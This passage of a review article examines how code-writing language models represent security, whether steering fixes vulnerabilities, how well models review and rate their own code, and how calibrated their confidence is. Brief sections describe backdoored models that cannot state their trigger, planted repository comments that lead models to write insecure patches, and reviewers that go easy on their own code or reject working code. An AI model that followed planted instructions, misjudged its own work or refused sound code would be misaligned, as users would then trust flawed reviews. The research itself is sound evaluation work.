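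*DeepGuard* tests a bonus of this kind. Li Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Seed-Coder-8B on pairs of secure and vulnerable code and recorded which tokens appeared in each. When the model wrote new code, they raised the scores of tokens associated with secure code and lowered the others. The strength of this adjustment depended on a security score for the prompt and stayed the same for the whole answer. With the adjustment, 80.7% of the programs worked and were secure. Without it, the figure was 61.5% for the fine-tuned model, about the same as for the original model (61.8%), and with random adjustments it was 61.1%. So nearly all of the improvement depended on a fixed preference for certain tokens, regardless of what the current line does. The adjustment also lowered the model's success rate on ordinary programming problems from 79.6% to 72.1%.

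Sandoval lists as open questions whether the account holds for other model designs and sizes, and whether several vectors can work together when a program has more than one risk. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026), Sandoval adds that other unsafe behaviour may be less neatly confined to one layer.

### Steering only when a probe raises an alarm

Steering at every token can damage code that was already fine. Yu and colleagues therefore used their probes, one for each weakness type, to decide when to intervene. At each new token *t*, every probe checks the hidden state *s*. If the probe for type *j* flags it, the method adds a correction for that type:

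*s* ← *s* + α(*t*)*v*ⱼ

The strength α(*t*) shrinks as the answer gets longer, because the effects of repeated corrections build up. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs in which CodeQL found none of the targeted flaws rose from 76.8% to 85.7% when a small neural network predicted the correction from the current hidden state, and to 84.0% when the correction was a plain difference of means. The 3-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.2 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter model at most 0.7.

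The team tested both features of the method on the 7-billion-parameter model, using the probe's direction as the correction. HumanEval measures success on ordinary programming tasks.

| Version | No flaw found | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Correction at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Correction after an alarm, constant strength | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| Correction after an alarm, shrinking strength | 84.3% | 82.0% |

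Correcting only after an alarm gave better results on both measures than correcting every token. This suggests that the hidden states contain useful information about risk while the code is still incomplete. But correcting less often might itself help, and the team did not try corrections at random moments for comparison. An added classifier, the probe, uses the information in the hidden states here, so the experiment does not show what the model itself does with it.

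The team tested functionality on different tasks, so the security figures include programs that don't work. Reversing the corrections to make the code less secure had mixed results. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the security figure by about one point for two of the four types of correction and raised it for the other two. Yu and colleagues suspect that the corrections for different weaknesses partly cancelled each other out because the team applied them all at once.

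### Attention heads that carry the signal and heads that matter

The clearest evidence that readable information and influential information can be in different places comes from Yan and Yao. For each attention head in Llama-3.1 8B, they had both a probe's accuracy and a measure of the head's influence. The influence comes from the experiment in which they switched off one head at a time, by setting its output to zero:

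preference = log *P*(safe answer) − log *P*(vulnerable answer)

effect of a head = preference without the head − normal preference

Each log probability is an average per token, so longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. A negative effect means the head normally favours the safe answer.

A head's probe accuracy was practically unrelated to its influence, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.02 for the five weakness types. The most influential head for each type ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. But Yan and Yao measured influence only for the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. A relationship that holds across all heads could fail to show up in the top quarter alone.

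They also steered the model at two sets of heads, using the same kind of vector. Steering the heads with the best probes reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 8.8 percentage points on average across the five types. Steering the most influential heads reduced it by 20.8 points, but more of the programs stopped working. Yan and Yao combine correctness and security into one score by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share without a detected flaw. Both sets of heads average 42.2% on this score, compared with 32.3% without steering.

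To limit the damage, Yan and Yao added a second vector, for correctness, at the heads that mattered most to it. This method, DuoSteer, raised the average combined score to 57.9%, with large differences between weakness types.

| Weakness type | Vulnerable, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
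| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |

These results are best cases, because Yan and Yao chose the steering strength using the same 51 to 70 tasks per type that they used to report results. When they chose it on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on four of the five types.

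The most successful case, unsafe deserialization, is also one of the simplest to fix. The flaw is loading stored data in a format that can run hidden commands, and the fix is usually to call a different function. A vector that merely favoured the safer function's name would therefore do well. That can't explain all the results, because code with cross-site scripting flaws also improved a great deal, and those fixes mostly add a check or a cleaning step.

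In *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, El Husseini, Izza and colleagues (2026) identified representations in Llama 3.1 that contribute to vulnerable code. Their tool, thea, intervenes when the model uses one of these representations. It improved security by about 15% across 30 weakness types and reduced SQL injection by 30%. They conclude that models learn vulnerable patterns and actively use them. Sandoval's explanation is that a warning is present but has too little influence, and both explanations could be true of the same model.

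Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, studied neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Strengthening some neurons and suppressing others could make three models better at recognising malicious Python packages, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models. The opposite change made the models give almost every package the same label, so some of these neurons may control a general tendency to give one answer. The experiment tested only detection, so it does not show whether changing these neurons affects the code a model writes.

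*GoodVibe* (2026) finds the neurons that most affect a model's verdict on whether code is secure, then trains only those neurons to make the model write safer code. Because the training changes the neurons, safer code afterwards would not show whether they influenced the model's code before training. The same limitation applies to *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026), which adds changes to, or subtracts them from, a model's weights instead of its hidden states.

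### Where the signal sits

The studies place the security signal in different parts of the network, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Separation of secure and insecure answers | Layer 15 of 32 |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Where steering changes a multiple-choice answer | Layers 13 to 15 of 32 |
| *DeepGuard* | Where a probe is most confident | 26 to 71% of the way through four models, last layer in a fifth |
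| Yan and Yao | Where a probe on finished code is most accurate | Layers 9 to 11 of 32 for four weakness types, last layer for one |
| Yan and Yao | Which attention heads affect the preference for safe code | Scattered over many layers |
| Yu and colleagues | Where a probe and its correction work best | Last attention block |
| Sandoval | Where the signal appears and where it takes effect | Appears early, takes effect at the last layer |

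Most of these results are compatible. Information that a layer adds to the hidden state can stay there for many layers, so a probe may find it far from where the model computed it or where it has an effect. The best layer also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the only model in *DeepGuard* whose signal was strongest at the last layer. Yu and colleagues, who also favour the end of the network, worked with the same family of models and got their largest gain with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

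Huang and colleagues argue that security information fades towards the last layer because that layer specialises in choosing the next token. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured the probe's confidence, which can fall without making the probe less accurate. They also found that combining the last four layers gave better code than using the last layer alone (80.7% against 73.8%), but in Seed-Coder-8B, the model they used for that test, the signal was strongest at layer 9 of 32. The result supports using several layers, but it doesn't test whether the middle layers have better information.

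Sandoval's account is in tension with the steering results from the middle layers. If the signal does nothing until the final layer, a vector added at layer 10 might still work by persisting to the end, but adding it near the end should then work at least as well. Wendlinger and colleagues found that late layers had little effect on multiple-choice answers. The influential heads that Yan and Yao identified are also spread over the network, which does not fit a failure confined to one layer. However, choosing a letter is a different task from writing a program, and each team computed its vectors differently. Settling the matter would require patching every layer of the same model while it writes the same programs.

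### Why steering can work on a signal the model ignores

Steering shows that the rest of the network responds to a direction when researchers add it, but the model may never produce that direction strongly enough to matter when it writes code without steering. Similarly, telling a programmer to "use a placeholder" will probably make the program safer, but it doesn't prove that the programmer was already thinking about injection.

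This is a practical concern at the strengths used in these experiments. Yan and Yao applied their safety vector at strengths of up to 5, where they say 1 corresponds to one standard deviation of normal variation. A hidden state that far from its usual range may affect later layers in ways it otherwise never would.

The model also seems able to write safer code by another route. Adding hints about common mistakes to the prompt cut the share of programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting from 54.9% to 15.7%. For all five weakness types, the hints changed the output of the influential heads in a direction almost perpendicular to the steering vector. So when the model wrote safer code in response to a hint, it hardly used the steering direction, at least at those heads.

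Removing a signal is a better test of whether a model relies on it. Researchers could take out the part of each hidden state that lies along the steering vector:

*a* ← *a* − (*a* · *v̂*)*v̂*

where *v̂* is the vector scaled to length 1. They would then give the model tasks that it normally completes securely. If it relied on this direction, it should start to write vulnerable code, while code unrelated to security should stay the same. Subtracting the whole vector, as Wendlinger and colleagues did, is a cruder test, because it can push the hidden state well past neutral.

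The closest existing evidence is Yan and Yao's experiment, in which switching off certain attention heads weakened the model's preference for safe code. Those heads therefore normally contribute to the preference. But a head carries many kinds of information, and setting its output to zero removes all of them. The experiment also used finished answers rather than code the model was writing. The heads could contribute to the preference because safe code is common in the training data, without the model representing the alternative as dangerous.

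## How well models find flaws in code they wrote themselves

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of most commercial models, but anyone can ask a model whether its code is secure. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues note in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that coding agents already review their own changes before submitting them. Such a review is useful only if the model catches a good share of its own flaws without flagging too much secure code.

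### How a self-review test works

The model first writes a program, such as the order lookup for the online shop. In a separate query, researchers then give the model this program and ask whether the code contains a vulnerability. They check the answer with an exploit test, a static analyser or a human expert. This check has to be independent of the model, because a model that joined the strings because it judged this safe may repeat the mistake when it reviews the code.

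Judging how well a model finds flaws takes two numbers, recall (the share of flaws it catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of secure programs it flags). A model can catch every flaw by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by clearing every program. Either strategy can still score high on accuracy, depending on how many of the programs are secure. If three quarters are secure, a model that clears everything is 75% accurate but finds no flaws. Balanced accuracy is safer because it averages recall and the share of secure programs cleared, so both strategies score 50%.

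The 69.9% that Sun and colleagues measured for coding agents is a share of flaws caught, with no false-alarm rate to go with it.

Comparing models is also difficult because each one reviews different code. A model that writes less secure code may look like the better reviewer because some of its flaws are obvious and easier to catch, while a model that writes more secure code leaves only subtle ones.

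### The 92% recall in CoV-Eval

Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, ran this test on 20 models as part of the CoV-Eval benchmark. Each model completed 324 unfinished programs, designed to invite 18 types of weakness, and then reviewed its own completions. The team reports that two small models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-7B, each found 92% of the vulnerabilities in their own code, while GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model, found only 73%.

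The team did not publish false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Those figures also show that the reported "recall", 92% for Llama 3 8B, is the share of secure programs that a model correctly cleared, not the share of vulnerable programs it caught. Llama 3 8B wrote 239 secure programs and 85 vulnerable ones. Its exact score of 92.05% is 220 out of 239, and no whole number out of 85 gives that percentage. The other models' scores follow the same pattern. Llama 3 8B gave 238 correct verdicts in total, so it caught only 18 of the 85 vulnerable programs.

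The table applies this calculation to seven of the models.

| Model | Vulnerable programs caught | Secure programs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66 of 81 (81%) | 65 of 243 (27%) | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 68 of 88 (77%) | 87 of 236 (37%) | 70% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 of 84 (61%) | 55 of 240 (23%) | 69% |
| InternLM2-7B | 25 of 89 (28%) | 18 of 235 (8%) | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 27 of 91 (30%) | 28 of 233 (12%) | 59% |
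| Llama 3 8B | 18 of 85 (21%) | 19 of 239 (8%) | 57% |
| CodeShell-7B | 104 of 105 (99%) | 218 of 219 (99.5%) | 50% |

The two models with the "92% recall" missed most of their own flaws. Llama 3 8B would have been slightly more accurate if it had labeled every program secure. CodeShell-7B, which has one of the lowest published scores, caught nearly every flaw, but only because it flagged 322 of its 324 programs. GPT-4-turbo had the best balanced accuracy of all 20 models, but only about half of its warnings were correct.

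Imperfect labels make these figures less reliable. The labels come from VC-Judge, a version of Llama 3 8B that the team fine-tuned to recognise vulnerabilities, which agreed with human experts on 74 to 78% of programs. VC-Judge also checks only for the weakness that each task is likely to produce, so the test counts a correct report of a different flaw as a false alarm.

CoV-Eval also includes 531 programs written by Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early GitHub Copilot. Of these, 477 are vulnerable, so a model that flags every program as vulnerable gets an F1 of 94.64%. Two models got exactly this score with a recall of 100%, so they flagged all 531 programs. GPT-4o's scores imply that it wrongly flagged 52 of the 54 secure programs. The test has too few secure programs to support Mou and colleagues' conclusion that most models identify vulnerable code well.

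GPT-4o flagged 99% of Codex's programs but only 48% of its own. Leniency towards its own code could explain the gap, but so could differences between the tests, since Codex's programs contained far more flaws and their labels did not come from VC-Judge. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed the opposite pattern, catching only half of Codex's vulnerable programs but flagging 321 of its own 324. Because the two models' results run in opposite directions, the gaps are more likely to come from how the tests were set up than from how models treat their own code.

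### An early test and a later claim

Before CoV-Eval, Gong, Gong and colleagues (August 2024) had four models each complete 121 Python tasks for *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, and 76% of the programs were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then reviewed all 484 programs, including their own. Each question named the weakness to look for, which made the task easier than an open review.

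GPT-4 correctly judged whether its own code was vulnerable 74.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 47.9% of the time. Always answering "vulnerable" would have been more accurate than either model. GPT-4 was about as accurate on the other models' code (71.9 to 76.9%), and GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate on it (40.5 to 43.0%), so neither was noticeably worse at judging its own code.

Most of the wrong verdicts in Gong and colleagues' study were missed flaws, although the team attributes the poor results mainly to false positives. GPT-4 gave 123 wrong verdicts, of which at most 15 were false positives, so it missed at least 108 of the 369 vulnerable programs, or 29%. GPT-3.5 missed at least 68%. The team calls the false-positive rates of 3.1% for GPT-4 and 4.3% for GPT-3.5 unacceptably high, but these are shares of all verdicts. As shares of the 115 secure programs, they could be as high as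 13% and 18%.

Both models are long obsolete. A more recent study, published by Morkonda and colleagues in May 2026, compares seven coding tools, although it also covers older systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The researchers write that language models can identify vulnerabilities in their own code and in code from other models, and ask why the models don't run this check before answering.

The evidence for that claim is thin. The only reviewer was GPT-4o, whose reports served as the study's labels for six weakness types. It reported about as many vulnerabilities in its own code (60) as in each of the other tools' code (53 to 69). But nobody checked those reports against an independent test, so they don't show how often GPT-4o was right.

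In some cases in the same study, a model wrote insecure code and added a comment warning that it was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". Other programs switched on a debugging mode that can let attackers run their own commands, with a comment telling the developer to switch it off before release. Morkonda and colleagues take the first kind of comment as a sign that the model was "aware" of the problem and put functionality first.

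These warnings are attached to particular lines and nobody asked for them, so they are better evidence that the model recognizes insecure code than a reply to a leading question would be. A simpler explanation is that the model may be reproducing a pattern from programming tutorials, which often put a warning next to a simplified, insecure example. The correct warning would appear beside the insecure line in either case. The study has no count of how often this happened, or of how many equally insecure programs had no warning.

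### What frontier models can do

Most of the reviewing models discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier, and models have since become much better at finding flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6's discovery of 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. Livshits reports that tools based on language models now find such flaws even in software that expert human testers have already examined closely.

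This seems to conflict with the results of Cichoń and Dmitruk, in which the newer Claude Opus 4.8 ordered only 58% of function pairs correctly, but the tasks are very different. Someone looking for flaws in a browser can follow data through the whole project and test a suspicion by attacking the program, while a model judging one isolated function can do neither. A list of discoveries also leaves out the flaws a model missed and the false leads that people or tools had to discard. The list proves that the model can find serious flaws, but the model could still judge individual functions poorly.

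Human programmers wrote most of Firefox. Livshits acknowledges that the growing evidence concerns manually written code, but sees every reason to expect the same for generated code. That seems reasonable, since an SQL injection works the same way whoever wrote it. But some flaws remain in a model's code because the model did not recognise the danger, and those should be harder for it to find than mistakes in other people's code. Others remain because nobody asked for secure code, and a review should catch many of them. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far more secure code after one sentence was added to the prompt.

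The result from Sun and colleagues is the closest to a 2026 measurement of how well models find security flaws in their own code. No published test seems to give both the share of flaws a current frontier model catches in code it wrote and its false-alarm rate.

### Whether models favour their own code

Several teams have tested language models for self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others. Early studies often counted how many times a model chose its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that this confuses bias with quality, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right.

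In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Two other models scored every answer, and the team kept only pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. The team then compared how often a model chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that did not include that model's answers. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were no less biased, and sometimes more biased. The models answered everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the result may not apply to code.

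In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) first tested whether models can recognise their own programs. They showed GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models one solution at a time and asked "did you write this?" Balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58% on three sets of programming tasks, hardly better than guessing. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, some scored above 80% and others around 30%. Most of them were choosing the longer solution, so models that write long programs seemed to recognise their own work, while those that write short ones usually picked the other model's.

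Barkhordar and Thapa also had models X and Y judge which of their two solutions was better, without naming the authors:

Δ = share choosing X's solution when X judges − share choosing X's solution when Y judges

If model X chooses its own solution 70% of the time and model Y chooses X's solution 60% of the time, Δ, the measure of self-preference, is 10 percentage points. Subtracting Y's rate removes the part of X's preference that may reflect real quality. Only Claude Haiku showed a clear preference for its own solutions, and that preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type annotations, renamed the local variables and standardised the formatting. Haiku seems to have favoured a style that it also writes in. A reviewer with this preference could still judge its own code too leniently, but it would be equally lenient with code from anyone who writes the same way.

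### The same conversation or a new one

Whether a model reviews code in the conversation where it wrote it or in a new one matters more than who the model thinks wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real problems in open-source projects and rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. The models gave their ratings in the same answer as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where a user presented the patch. Tests then showed which patches worked.

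| Where the model rated its own patch | AUC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same answer as the patch | 0.89 |

The difference came mainly from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

The team found a similar effect for security. It planted comments in the project files, supposedly from a maintainer, encouraging code with vulnerabilities such as SQL injection or path traversal, and kept only the patches that followed this advice. Models rated a patch as safer, and approved it more often, when they had written it earlier in the same conversation. In one setting, approval became five times as likely. Because all the patches were insecure, the experiment measures missed flaws but not false alarms, and a reviewer in a new conversation might also be harsher on secure patches.

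Telling a model "you wrote this" changed little by itself. The bias was also much weaker when the researchers placed another model's code in the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, so the format of the conversation can't be the whole explanation. Something about the model's own output makes a difference. This could be consistent with the finding that models hardly recognise their own code, since a model may respond to how familiar a text is without being able to identify its author. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research that traced self-preference to this kind of familiarity. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

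Companies often test a model reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code. The reviewer may do well on that test and still be too lenient with code it wrote earlier in the same conversation, so companies can easily overlook the problem.

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for the review. Another option is to use a different model. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings of GPT-5's patches were less inflated when they came from Claude Sonnet 4 than when they came from GPT-5 itself. But much of that advantage may come from reviewing the code without the original conversation, which GPT-5 could also do. In the early study by Gong and colleagues, which used a separate conversation for every review, GPT-4 judged its own code about as accurately as other models' code. A different model could still help if it has different gaps in its knowledge, but this evidence favors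 a strong model in a new conversation over a weak model from another company.

### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

A model can give different answers when a developer asks it to "check that this code is secure" than when asked to "find the vulnerabilities in this code". Shahriar and colleagues showed eight models the same functions with different surrounding text. For C and C++ they used 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and their fixed versions, all written by people.

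The table shows how a more alarming text changed the share of flaws found and the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Change in the text | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about a breach instead of praising smooth development | +21.5 / +21.7 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +19.9 / +20.6 |
| Asks for violations of security guidelines instead of compliance | +11.5 / +13.8 | +16.9 / +23.4 | +5.6 / +7.6 |
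| Says an earlier scan found the code vulnerable instead of safe | −9.3 / −10.9 | +28.1 / +32.4 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Names a junior developer as the author instead of a senior security engineer | −4.4 / −5.8 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +3.8 / +3.4 |

The two rates almost always moved together, and the false-alarm rate moved further in eleven of the twelve cases. So the alarming text made most models more likely to flag code without making them better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without naming the actual flaw. GPT-5.2 flagged less code after an earlier "vulnerable" verdict and more after a "safe" one.

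The test may understate the value of the extra warnings. The two versions of a function are nearly identical, so anything that leads a model to flag one will usually lead it to flag the other. In ordinary projects, many secure functions have little in common with vulnerable ones, so a model that issues more warnings might still not flag them. The researchers also limited each explanation to ten words, which may have left some models too little space to analyse the code.

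Text inside the code can have a similar effect. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added the comment "Correct code" to right and wrong solutions to programming contests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then recognised 15 to 19 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, depending on the language, and GPT-4o recognised 9 to 12 points fewer. Claude also accepted 15 to 19 points more of the right solutions, so here, too, the comment made the model more likely to approve both right and wrong code.

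The study tested older models on ordinary correctness rather than security, but its result is a concern for self-review because models routinely comment their own code. A model might write "validate the path to prevent traversal attacks" above a check that fails to do so. When the same model reviews the function, it reads that claim of security along with the code. Removing comments before the review would avoid this, but it would also remove those that explain what the code should do.

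### Rejecting code that works

Asking for more thorough answers can create the opposite problem. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The tasks were short and came from three collections, and each task had a correct and a faulty program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a yes or no, an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

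On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any problem. The second prompt reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from four out of 164 to none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26% and 62% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark and the prompt.

Asking a model for a fix seems to push it towards finding something to repair, which may explain why it wrongly rejects code. In almost half of the wrong rejections, the model's explanation cited faulty logic, often without an example to prove it. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that was not in the task. Some rejections may be more reasonable than they look, because short task descriptions leave the handling of unusual inputs open to interpretation.

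This may well be worse for security, because almost any program could have another safeguard. A reviewer could criticize the safe order lookup for not limiting how many requests a visitor can make. That might be sensible advice, but the missing limit is not evidence of an exploitable flaw. A developer who gets ten such warnings per function will probably stop reading them.

The high rejection rates are consistent with the AUC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found, because a model can rank programs correctly and still set its cut-off for approval too high. The tasks and models also differed. Still, asking a reviewer for a rating and choosing the cut-off on code with known labels may work better than asking for a verdict.

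### Knowing the habit without knowing the instance

A model can also have correct information about the code it generally writes. In *Tell me about yourself*, published in January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code that the training examples never described as insecure. When later asked about itself, the model described the code it writes as insecure. It had no program to analyse, so the answer must have come from changes made by the training. Models that the team trained to make risky economic choices could also describe that habit.

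This is evidence of self-knowledge about general habits, but a code review requires identifying which particular programs are vulnerable. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 80 of them are vulnerable. It might correctly report that most of its code is insecure, but give every program the same 80% chance of being vulnerable. Its warnings would not help anyone find the 20 secure programs, and its AUC would be 0.5. Another model might identify all 80 vulnerable programs when it reads them, but answer that it always writes secure code when asked about its code in general.

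A model's general description of its code as insecure may also not reflect information about specific flaws. Training on insecure code could lead a model to represent itself as careless or unreliable overall, and it would then probably describe its code as insecure without representing anything about SQL queries or file paths. Ordinary models may also be repeating what people have written about models like them, since their training data includes articles about the flaws in AI-generated code.

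Betley and colleagues found a similar limit with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The fine-tuned models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger.

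## How well a model's confidence matches the security of its code

A developer who can't review everything a coding assistant writes could have the assistant estimate the probability that each program is secure, then check the programs with the lowest probabilities first. For this to work, the probabilities should be well calibrated, and secure programs should get higher probabilities than insecure ones. The AUC measures how often they do.

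### Four measures of confidence

In the formulas below, *p*ᵢ is the model's rating of program *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it is not, and N is the number of programs. The overconfidence gap is the average rating minus the share of secure programs:

gap = (1/N) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

Ratings that are too high and too low can cancel out in this average. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the problem by sorting the programs into ten bins according to their ratings. It compares the average rating with the secure share in each bin *b*, which contains *n*_b programs:

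ECE = Σ (*n*_b / N) · |average rating in *b* − secure share in *b*|

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual ratings:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Finally, the False Trust rate is the share of all programs that are insecure although the model rated them at least 0.8.

Suppose a model rates ten functions 0.9 each and only two are secure. All ten are in the same bin, with an average rating of 0.9 and a secure share of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.7 and the gap is +0.7. The Brier score is (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.65. Eight of the ten highly rated functions are insecure, so the False Trust rate is 80%. The table compares these ratings with two other ways of rating the same functions.

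| Ratings | ECE | Gap | Brier | False Trust | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.7 | +0.7 | 0.65 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for the two secure ones, 0.3 for the rest | 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.09 | 0% | 1 |

A model that always answers 0.2 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its ratings don't help in choosing which functions to check. The third set of ratings separates the secure functions from the others perfectly but has a higher ECE. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which every answer gets a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours, so the errors are easy to predict even though the ECE is zero.

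The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so it puts the three sets in a more useful order. But it is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a share *r* of the programs is secure, a model that always answers *r* gets a Brier score of *r*(1 − *r*). Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, therefore report a skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier / [*r*(1 − *r*)]

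A positive score means the ratings are better than this constant answer. According to the paper, the German weather service considers a score of 0.05 the minimum for a good forecast.

### Stated confidence in 36,000 programs

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, June 2026) was the first large study of security calibration. It used 100 Python tasks from the SALLM benchmark, each prone to a particular security weakness. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, for a total of 36,000 programs. Automatic tests checked whether each program worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. The GPT and Gemini models were far behind the leading models when the experiments ran in February 2026.

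In a separate query, the researchers asked each model for the probability that its program was secure. The table averages the results over all temperatures. Each model's average stated probability can be calculated from its secure share and overconfidence gap.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Average stated confidence | 60% | 40% | 47% |
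| ECE | 0.463 | 0.254 | 0.414 |
| Brier score | 0.377 | 0.258 | 0.368 |
| Brier score for always giving the secure share | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| False Trust rate | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |

All three models were overconfident, and temperature made almost no difference. Their Brier scores were far worse than if they had always given the share of programs that were secure as their confidence. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model would need to know that share. But each model would also have scored better by giving its own average rating every time, so the variation in its ratings made its score worse. For GPT-4o-mini, that average was 60%, which would have given a Brier score of about 0.34. The study doesn't report an AUC, and higher ratings may still have gone to safer programs slightly more often.

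Siddiq and colleagues obtained confidence in three other ways. In one, the model listed possible vulnerabilities before giving its rating. GPT-4o-mini's ECE with this method was 0.55 at temperature 0 but only about 0.07 at the highest temperatures. As its ECE improved, its average rating fell from about 70% to 15%, close to the share of programs that were secure. Its Brier score at temperature 1 was 0.12, still no better than the constant answer (0.11). There is no sign that its ratings distinguished its secure programs from the others.

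Another method had an ECE of 0.00 for all three models. It takes the 20 programs a model wrote for a task and uses the share that passed the security check as the confidence for each of them. If five pass, all 20 get a confidence of 0.25, which is exactly the share that are secure. This doesn't show that the models know which programs are insecure, because the confidence is calculated from the test results it is supposed to predict. Developers would need an exploit test to compute it, and they could then use the test results directly.

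The method's Brier scores are still useful because they measure how much the results vary between attempts at the same task. For GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1, the score was 0.03, compared with a total variation of 0.11, so roughly 70% of the variation in whether its programs were secure came from differences between tasks. The last method uses the probabilities of the program's tokens, which other studies have examined in more detail (see below).

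### Broken programs counted as insecure

The researchers asked the model how likely the code was to be secure, assuming it passed its functional tests, but they counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. Suppose a model writes the order lookup with a placeholder but misspells the table name. It could reasonably answer that the code is 95% likely to be secure if it works, and the researchers would count this as overconfidence.

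Most of the programs were in fact broken. Only 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked, 54% of Gemini's and 14% of Qwen's. Siddiq and colleagues recalculated the ECE for working programs only:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 0.464 | 0.252 | 0.413 |
| Working programs only | 0.294 | 0.153 | 0.286 |

The study presents running functional tests before asking about security as a way to improve calibration. That is sensible advice, but the ratings of the working programs are the same in both calculations. The lower figures are better estimates of how well the models judged security, and they suggest that around a third of the original error came from the mismatch. The remaining error is large. The study gives no Brier scores for working programs, so it is unclear whether the ratings would beat a constant answer on those programs.

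The False Trust rates have the same problem. About 8% of Qwen's programs worked but were insecure, while its False Trust rate was 38.3%, so at least four fifths of its False Trust cases must have been broken programs. For GPT-4o-mini, the minimum is a little over a third.

### What the False Trust rate leaves out

GPT-4o-mini's False Trust rate is about 33%, meaning that about a third of all its outputs are insecure and have a confidence rating above 0.8. Siddiq and colleagues instead describe this figure as the share of outputs rated above 0.8 that are insecure. That share is much higher, and it is the one a developer who accepts only highly rated programs needs to know.

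Of every 100 programs from GPT-4o-mini, about 34 were highly rated and insecure. Only 14 were secure at all, so at most 14 could have been highly rated and secure. The insecure share of the highly rated programs was therefore at least

33.9 / (33.9 + 14.1) ≈ 71%

The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. These figures also count broken programs as insecure. Even so, a rating of 0.8 or more from any of these models was a poor reason to skip a review.

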